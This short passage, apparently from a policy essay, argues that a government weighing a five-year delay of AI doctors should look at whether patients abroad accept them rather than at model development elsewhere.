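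However, the development of new models elsewhere may matter little to a government deciding whether to delay AI doctors by five years. It needs to know whether patients and clinics in other countries will accept AI doctors, and whether it could adopt the same systems later. If patients in Bangkok and São Paulo also insist on a human doctor, the delay will not put its country far behind others.
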